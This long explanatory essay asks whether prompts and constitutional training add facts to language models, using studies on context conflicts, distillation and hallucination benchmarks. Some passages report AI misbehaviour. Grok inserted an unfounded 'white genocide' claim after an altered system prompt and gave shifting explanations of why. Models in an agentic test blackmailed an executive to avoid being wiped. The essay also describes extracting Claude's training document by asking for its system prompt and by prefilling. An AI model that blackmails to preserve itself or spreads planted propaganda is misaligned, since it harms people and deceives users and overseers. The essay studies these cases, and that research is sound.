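In the earlier example of 100 facts, lifting the developer's ban on certain subjects would raise the score from 52 to 62. Perfect recall would raise it to 95, and no wording of the prompt could do better except by luck. A single sentence telling the model to answer everything wrongly could lower the score most of the way to zero, even if the person who wrote it knew none of the answers.

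Prompts can probably improve answers less than the formula allows, because developers have already trained models to give good answers by default. A model told "You are a world-class expert" was mostly trying to answer like one already, whereas a model told "You are a toddler" has to change how it answers.

### Prompts that do raise scores

Some prompts that don't contain the answers clearly raise scores, but they do so in several ways other than adding knowledge.

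A few improve recall. Thinking before answering does this, as does a paragraph of related text. Both raise r, and neither stores anything.

Other prompts improve reasoning, or at least make it longer. Two of the models Hu and colleagues tested had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Every kind of persona raised their MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert was little better than a random persona. The reasoning score of one of these models, based on Qwen, rose from 5.75 to 6.28 with random personas and to 6.70 with the matching expert. But its score on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, fell from 52.6% to about 35% with either. If the personas had supplied expertise, that score should not have fallen.

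Format also accounts for part of the gains. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the science persona adds no facts and instead steers the answer towards a structure that the marking model scores higher. Extraction questions include the text that the answer comes from, so the persona improves reading and layout there. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, four worked examples raised accuracy mainly by stopping the model from always answering yes.

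Finally, a prompt can lead a model to give answers it would otherwise withhold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 mini because it guessed at almost everything, though it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini often abstained. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini became the more accurate of the two once the prompt explained how the answers would be scored. Zong and colleagues found the opposite effect, in which an instruction kept the model from giving correct answers that it could otherwise give.

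It is unclear why expert personas made Gemini 2.0 Flash more accurate. Engineering questions often involve calculation, so the personas may have led the model to work through more steps, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from them on the same questions. Testing the personas on simple closed-book questions, with a fixed answer format and the same amount of thinking, would show whether better recall contributed to the gain.

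## What happens when a prompt states the fact itself?

When a prompt contains the sentence "The Democrats won the House", a model with no midterm results in its weights can still name the winner. To do this, it has to move information from that sentence to the position where it generates its answer.

### How a fact travels through the context

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the context, and each block updates these vectors in turn. Within a block, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

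Attention works by matching. The model computes three further vectors for each token: a query (roughly, what information would be useful here), a key (what this token has to offer) and a value (the information itself). It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the earlier ones and adds up their values, giving more weight to the better matches. In a simplified form called linear attention, the output at token x is

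A(x) = v_x + Σ (q_x · k_i) v_i,

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens i, and q · k is large when a query and a key point in similar directions. Standard transformers first turn these matching scores into proportions that add up to 1.

In the midterm example, an early block might copy information about "Democrats" into the vector at "House", the last word of the sentence. When the user asks who won the House, the query at the end of the question can match the key at that earlier "House" and retrieve the winner. The actual computation is more complicated and uses many blocks, but the fact still comes from the prompt, and the weights supply only the ability to look things up in a text, which the model learned in pretraining.

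### A temporary change to the weights

Reading a prompt leaves the weights alone, but it has the same effect on the output as changing them briefly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this for a transformer block. Take one token of the question. Let a be the output of attention at that token without the sentence about the House, and a′ the output with it. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that receives this output. Then the block gives the same result without the sentence if W changes by

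ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′, which is what the network would have received with the sentence in place. Many other matrices would also do this, but ΔW is the smallest. It has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

For example, suppose attention outputs a = (2, 0) without the sentence and a′ = (2, 1) with it, and W keeps the first number and triples the second. The network then receives (2, 0) without the sentence and (2, 3) with it. The formula gives a ΔW that adds one and a half times the first number to the second, so the changed matrix turns a into (2, 3), the same result as with the sentence. But at another token, where attention without the sentence gives (0, 2), this ΔW adds nothing. If the sentence changes attention's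 output there too, that token needs its own ΔW.

The formula requires that a isn't all zeros, and it leaves out the skip connections in real transformers, which carry the output of attention around the feed-forward network as well as through it. With skip connections, the result still holds if a′ − a is also added to the constants at the end of the block. In a stack, every block needs its own pair of changes. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, where the two computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the kind of block in Google's Gemma models, provided that certain intermediate values aren't zero. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour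 (2025) extended it to other token positions and to blocks with layer normalisation, again testing it only on regression.

The change disappears when the context is removed because the model never stored it. Running the model doesn't involve calculating ΔW, which only describes a different calculation that would have produced the same output. Without the sentence in the prompt, a′ equals a, so the formula gives ΔW = 0.

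Dherin and colleagues did approximate the changes for many questions with one fixed matrix. It worked better on new questions as they fitted it to more examples, though they showed this only in a one-layer model doing regression. A developer who added such a matrix to a language model's weights and saved the result would be editing the model rather than prompting it.

The theorem holds for any text and even for a network with random weights. "Be brief" has its own ΔW, and so does a paragraph of gibberish. Being able to write a prompt's effect as a weight change therefore doesn't show whether the prompt changed the model's knowledge or only its behaviour.

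### Dates, notices and search results

The simplest fact that only the context can supply is the current date, which Anthropic includes in its system prompts. A model can combine the date with facts stored in its weights. If the prompt gives a date in December 2026 and the weights contain the election calendar, the model can infer that the midterms are over, but not who won them.

Developers often add directions on how to use a fact. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, also contains the notice about the models that Anthropic suspended under export controls. Anthropic tells Claude in the notice to confirm the events, not to deny the suspension, and to look for newer information when it can search, because things may have changed since the notice was written. A fact in a prompt can go out of date just like one in the weights, but a developer can correct it by editing a sentence.

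Web search can also supply the fact, without a developer having to write the notice. Software around the model runs the search and puts the results into the context, where the model reads them. This can help only if the model requests a search. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether questions about the US midterms triggered one, using more than 200 prompts in three variations each.

### The same facts in context and in training

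A model can also reason more easily with a fact in its context than with one it has learned by fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and facts that couldn't have been in its pretraining data. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then checked which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

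One set of documents described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the documents always gave the name before the description, and the model had to choose the name that matched a description. With the documents in its prompt, it was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, although guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had appeared at the ends of sentences in training, whatever the question. The model also did much better with documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on simple logic problems with nonsense words, such as concluding that all troff are yomp if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon.

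The advantage was smaller on a richer set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with made-up names. After fine-tuning, the model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Neither method did well on categories whose only stated fact was the larger category they belonged to, and context added very little.

Lampinen and colleagues also closed much of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. They had a model read the documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked as well as putting the original documents in the prompt, and sometimes better. The original documents already implied all these conclusions, so the weights could hold the facts in a flexible form once the training text stated more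 of what followed from them.

The study tested only one model, which is now old. The nonsense words may have put the context at a disadvantage, since the model did worse at reading about the celebrities when they had nonsense names. The model's performance also suffered as the text grew, so for the largest sets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

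The model had learned nothing about Daphne Barrington that could contradict the prompt. The line about Trump's presidency in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt, which Willison described, conflicted with what the model had learned about 2020. That line was correct, but researchers usually study such conflicts with false prompts, because a false answer is easy to trace to its source.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On average, the models still named the real capital about 30% of the time. Larger models did so more often, but model families differed widely. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made the standard Ministral 3 models 41 percentage points more likely to name the real capital and Qwen 3 models 10 points less likely.

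Small changes to the prompt made an even bigger difference. Replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" and left the city blank shifted the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points in one Qwen model. An irrelevant passage about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised one older model's rate of repeating the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in many newer models. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it. Fouilhé and colleagues also checked which answer was ahead after each block of the network, and found a clear gap between the two only in the second half.

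When the prompt contained no false statement, the smaller models named the right author for 0% of the books in the test. So when they repeated a false author from the prompt, it did not conflict with any fact they had stored.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested commercial and larger open models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each false statement named a wrong answer of the right type, such as a different director. The table shows how often the model adopted the false answer. In the middle column, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In the last column, which covers 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

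| Model | False statement, then question | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

How well known a fact was mattered mainly once the model had committed to a false answer. Claude then accepted that answer for 95% of the most obscure facts and 72% of the best known. The false answer also had to appear as the model's own earlier turn, although GPT-5.5 adopted it 98% of the time even when the user's message only mentioned it ("You said ...").

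The models answered only 40% to 62% of these questions correctly without a document, so accepting the document's answer was often sensible. That can't fully explain the results, because in the "You said" version GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer just as often when it had been right as when it had been wrong. A single sentence followed by a question about it also looks like a reading exercise, so the models may have been answering according to the text rather than claiming it was true.

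An instruction to rely on stored knowledge doesn't always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They first asked each model in several ways to find its usual answer, then gave it a passage and told it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for a different one. The figure was 71.8% when the passage was absurd, such as one that blamed the grooves on a dance party. Jeripity Venkata's false statements were single sentences, and some were silly, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul. That may be why GPT-5.5 was so much better at ignoring them.

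A model's stored knowledge can also affect its output when it should use only the context. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer purely from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages consistent with its stored knowledge. They also describe a case in which GPT-4o, acting as a grader, had only to check whether an answer matched the official one, that a toothache is treatable at home. The answer did say so, but it also repeated advice from an absurd passage about sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong.

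A false statement in the prompt can change which answer a model asserts, but it doesn't seem to overwrite the stored fact, even for the length of a conversation. With the same false sentence in the prompt, Claude almost always adopted the false answer by default but rarely did when told to use its own knowledge. Other tests are needed to show whether a model also reasons from a prompted falsehood and sticks to it under questioning.

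### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, a system prompt led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to add remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on the social network X about unrelated subjects. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025). The claim of a genocide is unfounded. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are robberies.

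xAI's own statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, gave the cause as an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company didn't publish the altered wording, but promised to put Grok's system prompts online from then on, and xAI keeps a public collection of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

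The remarks had largely stopped by the next day, which fits a change of prompt. That day, Grok told Nolan and Smith that the claim was "widely debunked". If the weights were the same throughout, as xAI's explanation implies, they already held the information that contradicted the claim. Grok even gave some of it while the altered prompt was in force. In a reply about how often the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, it brought up the supposed genocide and then added that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime. The prompt was more successful at getting Grok to raise the subject than at getting it to assert the claim.

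Grok's own explanations are weaker evidence. It told Fortune, Nolan and Smith's magazine, that its creators had directed it to accept the genocide as real, and that this conflicted with its design. Its prompt might have contained such an instruction, or Grok might have generated a plausible explanation from the question. Its explanations also changed with the circumstances. NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC, using several accounts, got replies about an instruction on the Wednesday, and that by Thursday morning Grok said it "wasn't programmed" to promote harmful ideologies. It later blamed a "rogue employee", much in line with the statement xAI had just posted.

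None of this establishes what Grok believed, meaning what it would rely on when reasoning about something else. To find out, someone would have had to ask it related questions that didn't mention genocide while the altered prompt was in use, such as asking it to estimate how many of South Africa's murder victims were white farmers.

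## What does constitutional training teach a model?

An altered prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in use, which is why Grok largely stopped bringing up South Africa within a day. Constitutional training has more lasting effects because it changes the model's weights. Whether it also adds facts to the weights depends partly on who or what writes the training data.

### The original method

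In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, which complied with many harmful requests, and wrote 16 short principles about harm.

In the researchers' example, someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. They then add an instruction to the context, telling the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its answer. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next, they tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against getting into the neighbour's wifi.

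The researchers ran this cycle of critique and revision four times on each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the critiques and principles. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful.

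Reinforcement learning came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A second model read both answers and one of the principles, such as choosing what a wise and polite person would more likely say, and estimated the probability that each answer was better. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgements and used its scores as the reward. They still used human comparisons for helpfulness. Too much of this training made the model formulaic, and it began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

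### Documents, conversations and grades

Developers still use revised answers and comparisons, but by 2026 they had added other kinds of data. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce material that helps it learn and understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic makes some of this data. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits each into subtypes, one of which might be a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It then writes several documents of each subtype with the constitution in its context. A new instance of Claude edits them, and a final scoring step removes those that don't fit the constitution. The model being trained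 then learns to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining.

In one of the conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in its context.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined documents, conversations and grading in a smaller experiment on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their constitutions had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. Claude models wrote the documents and graded answers during RL. After training, the model almost always chose a listed cheese over the alternative and an American company over a foreign one, which it had rarely done before.

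Training also taught the models something about the reasons for their rules. In one version of the constitution, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. In another, the other four rules were derived from American interests. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the one trained on the first version cited its constitution, and the one trained on the second cited benefits to America.

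### A teacher that has read the constitution

For the conversations, Khursheed and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, then trained it to give the same answers without the constitution. This is constitutional distillation, a form of context distillation, which can use any text in place of the constitution.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* distinguishes two forms of context distillation. In the off-policy form, the student learns from answers the teacher writes, as in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. In the on-policy form, the student writes the answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a score for each token.

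 In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which uses the on-policy form, training minimises the average over the answer's tokens of

Σ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, S(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v, and T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to it after reading the extra text. The sum is zero when the two agree completely.

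Suppose the question is who won the House in November 2026, and the result is not in the model's weights. Without the constitution, the model starts its answer with "I" (as in "I don't know") 20% of the time, "Democrats" 50% and "Republicans" 30%. With a constitution that asks for candour, it starts with "I" 80% of the time and splits the rest in the same proportion, 12.5% to 7.5%. Using logarithms to base 2, the sum is

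0.2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

Training reduces this to zero by making the student start with "I" 80% of the time. The odds between the two parties stay at 5 to 3. In a real model the odds might shift a little, but the shift wouldn't depend on who won.

If the constitution included the sentence "The Democrats won the House", the teacher would put nearly all its probability on "Democrats", and the student would learn the result. Distillation can therefore pass on facts as well as behaviour. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes the text in the teacher's context as knowledge for the student to internalise.

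In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) distilled a constitution into student models. The constitution described the model as cautious with money and gave a formula for exactly how cautious, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 for certain. The two Gemma students came close to matching their teachers' choices. The two Qwen students improved much less, although their teachers followed the constitution about as well as the Gemma teachers did. The larger Gemma student seems to have learned the caution better than the formula. On gambles near the break-even point, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

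A student can also pick up unintended habits. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), reading a safety constitution made the teacher's answers too short and too cautious, and the distillation loss amplified the problem.

### Why this should add no outside facts

In both of the earlier imagined worlds, where different parties win the House, a model whose training text ended in May 2026 starts constitutional training with the same weights, constitution and prompts. It then answers the prompts, and criticises and compares its own answers. If the random choices are also the same, every training example is the same, and the two runs end with identical weights. The training therefore can't add any information about which party won.

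In the notation of information theory, with F standing for the fact,

I(F; new weights) ≤ I(F; old weights, constitution, prompts),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the old weights, the constitution and the prompts reveal nothing about who won, the new weights can't either.

Each comparison carries at most one bit, since the judge only picks A or B. The 182,831 machine-made comparisons in Bai and colleagues' study could therefore have carried at most about 23 kilobytes. But facts can be small, and naming one of two parties takes a single bit. Comparisons can teach facts slowly, but not facts the judge doesn't know.

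The one-bit limit also applies only when the judge simply picks A or B. Bai and colleagues mostly trained on the judge's probabilities, such as 70% for A. In distillation, the teacher supplies probabilities for every token. These signals can carry more than one bit each, but they contain no outside facts if they come from the same weights and constitution.

The argument concerns what the weights encode, so it doesn't rule out better recall. Lampinen and colleagues made facts easier to use by having a model restate its training documents, and self-written training data might have a similar effect. The argument also doesn't rule out new errors. If a judge fails to detect that VeryEasyHack doesn't exist, training may make the model more confident that it exists.

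### Where facts can get in

The original method already gave people ways to introduce facts the model lacked. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts about harm, and any of these could have mentioned such a fact. People also made the helpfulness comparisons, so a worker who knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia could mark down an answer that named Sydney.

A student model may learn more new facts from a stronger teacher. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model than the students, wrote the answers that the students learned to prefer. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* also uses answers from frontier models to remedy its teacher's terseness, after the base model rewrites them in its own style. Anthropic generates its training data with its frontier model of the time. In all these cases, the training text may contain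 facts that the student's weights lack. It is unclear how many of these facts the student learns, since the teacher's answers mostly demonstrate how to respond and include facts only incidentally.

With web search, the judge's verdicts could contain information from outside the model. In Bai and colleagues' study, the judge saw only the conversation, the two answers, a principle and some worked examples. A judge that could look up the midterm results could favour the answer naming the right party. But it could reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes wrote one. If one answer in a thousand were correct, about one pair in 500 would include a correct answer.

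Training on documents can teach a model the widest range of facts, because documents can state any fact directly, even one the model would never have guessed. Researchers use the same kind of training to implant false facts on purpose. Anthropic tries to keep such facts out of its constitutional documents. Kutasov and colleagues instruct Claude to include no factual information about the world beyond what the constitution contains, and to leave out dates, links and people with credentials. They tell the instance of Claude that edits the documents to be especially critical of detailed claims about the outside world, because false ones could cause the trained model to hallucinate.

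These precautions leave one source of facts, the constitution itself. If the training works as intended, the model should learn what the constitution contains.

### Teaching Claude its constitution

To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on several sets of documents about the constitution. Some sets described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described how Claude tends to behave. They also turned each set into chat data by having Claude write a user question for each document, with a lightly reworded version of the document as the answer. The chats contained nearly the same information as the documents.

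Every set of documents beat its chat version on factual recall of the constitution and on a test for hallucinations about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that documents work better because models learn facts from them throughout pretraining, whereas chat data mostly teaches models how to use facts they have already learned. Chat data might even teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the constitution. That explanation is untested, but the comparison shows that the form of the data affects what the model learns.

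Models that recalled the constitution better gave answers closer to it on open-ended questions. They also did better in a test where the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Those with higher recall scores blackmailed Kyle less often. Recall may not have caused the good behaviour, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could have improved both. Kutasov and colleagues also report that RL improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores.

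Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour. Such stories teach few facts about the constitution, so knowing its contents can't fully explain the improvement. The stories may have changed what the model expects an AI character to do.

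Examples of good behaviour were more effective when they included good reasons. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptations much like those in the tests lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated similar transcripts with a few sentences about ethics and honesty in the system prompt, and removed those sentences before training. This off-policy distillation lowered the rate to about 3%.

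One result suggests that a model can learn facts about Claude without fully applying them to itself. After training on the documents, the models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained after fine-tuning on high-quality answers about values and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character.

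### The soul document

Opus 4.5 had already provided evidence that a text about values can become stored knowledge. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that a user named Richard Weiss asked the model for its system prompt on the day of its release in November 2025, and the output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss had the model write out this section ten more times, and the only difference he saw was one missing parenthesis. The full text was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's character and Anthropic's reasons for shaping it.

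A model can invent the same text repeatedly, so repetition alone doesn't prove that the text was real. But Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that it was based on a real document, and that the company had trained Claude on that document, including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, though most were fairly faithful to the document.

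The document wasn't in the system prompt, so the model must have produced it from its weights. It is very unlikely to have learned the text from comparisons alone. Even at two bits per token, a rough guess, 14,000 tokens contain 28,000 bits, each of which would have to come from a judgement between two answers. The model is much more likely to have learned it through supervised learning, which trains it to predict text directly.

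It is less clear at which stage of training Claude learned the text. Weiss recovered it partly by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. He noted that he was using the finished Claude, so he couldn't tell whether its base model had learned the text too. The recovered text's accuracy is also not easy to check against the published constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) put the published version at over 35,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the recovered text, and Askell had said that the document was still changing.

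*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers pretrained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens. For some of the models, they added short first-person comments citing numbered articles of a constitution to about a tenth of the documents. They then removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article. Averaged over five articles, models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article 21% as often as usual, while a model without the comments never cited it. The knowledge that these articles existed must have come from pretraining, and it carried over to the model's answers as an assistant.

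### General knowledge under different constitutions

If constitutional training adds only what the constitution and the data contain, scores on general knowledge should stay about the same. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on Anthropic's constitution of the time with one trained on principles drawn from statements by about 1,100 Americans. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The comparison is unusually clean because everything else was identical, including the random seeds.

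The model with the public's constitution scored 72.3% on MMLU and the other scored 72.4%. On school mathematics they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. The public's constitution included a principle against giving information without high confidence that it is valid, which made no visible difference to these scores. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. Both had the same pretraining, so they probably differed in what they would assert rather than in their knowledge.

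That study compares two constitutions with each other, whereas Dhoot and colleagues compared models before and after training. All four models' average scores on a corrected version of MMLU stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their scores before training. Scores on GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions, rose for three of the four. Control constitutions produced scores in the same range, so there is little reason to attribute the rise to the constitution's content.

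Maiya and colleagues found larger changes when they trained three small models on constitutions of about ten first-person statements each. The table shows the models' MMLU scores before and after training on three of the constitutions, with standard errors of a little over three points.

| Model | Before | Loving | Flourishing | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 53.9% |
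| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 56.8% |

The "loving" constitution describes a gentle assistant, and the "flourishing" constitution describes one devoted to humanity's good. Neither changed MMLU scores much, and the largest gain was 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The teacher was a much larger model, but few of its extra facts seem to have reached the students.

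The "misalignment" constitution describes an assistant that gives plausible but misleading advice, and many of its training examples contained subtly wrong answers. Training on it lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.5 points but Qwen's by less than one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. Qwen could apparently still pick the right answers on MMLU while favouring false ones on TruthfulQA, which looks more like a change in what it asserts than a loss of facts.

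Maiya and colleagues conclude that only this constitution notably affected capabilities, but the two benevolent constitutions also lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about seven points, well outside the margin of error, and raised its score on a test of common sense by about ten. All these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so changes in how a model responds to the format could explain some of the gains and losses.

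Training on documents about a constitution may temporarily lower a model's test scores. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, scores on GPQA fell after this training, then recovered to near the original level by the end of RL. The later stages also included mathematics and coding problems, so the recovery may not be due to constitutional training. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in general capabilities when they added the constitutional comments near the end of pretraining, but only in their larger models. They suggest that the drop may be due to chance, or that the models used some of their limited capacity to represent the persona instead of facts.

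## Can training on behaviour alone change what a model says is true?

Constitutional training left most general knowledge scores roughly unchanged, but the tests were mostly multiple choice. In ordinary use, a model can also decline to answer, hedge, or go along with a user's mistake. Training can make these behaviours more or less common even if the training data contains no facts about the topic. The share of true statements in a model's output can therefore rise or fall while its stored knowledge stays the same.

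### When guessing pays

If a developer trains a model with RL on factual questions and doesn't penalise wrong answers, a guess with even a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so training makes guessing more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, however unsure the model is. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but says "I don't know".

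Kalai and colleagues mainly criticise public benchmarks. Developers compete on these, so they have a reason to prefer training methods that raise the scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a false claim.

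Rewards aren't the only source of guessing. Pretraining teaches a model to write plausible text, and when a fact follows no pattern, like an obscure person's birthday, a wrong date is as plausible as the right one. For a pretrained model whose confidence matches its accuracy, Kalai and colleagues derived the bound

error rate ≥ share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text,

minus some small corrections. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Post-training could turn guesses like these into abstentions, but a developer who scores only correct answers gives the model no reason to abstain.

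The argument explains why training might encourage guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more but got only two more right. If the two models had roughly the same factual knowledge, about 4% of o4-mini's extra guesses were correct. That assumption is uncertain, because the models may differ in much more than how often they guess.

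### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

A better comparison uses two versions of one model and a benchmark that reports errors separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built such a benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. It has two main measures besides accuracy. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

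wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained),

so it covers only the questions that the model failed to get right. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Per 100 questions, that is about 39 wrong answers for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5.

Three months later Google updated Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the new version's accuracy was 53%, similar to the old one's, but its hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50%. Google may have changed many things between versions, and the model also improved at coding and physics. But the benchmark result is what we would expect if training had made the model guess less often without changing its stored facts.

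The table gives the SimpleQA figures, followed by results from AA-Omniscience. The last two rows come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Most AA-Omniscience figures are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
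| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list in early November 2026, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score because it gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The first column is the better guide to which model has stored more facts, though only a rough one, since a cautious model withholds some answers it could have given.

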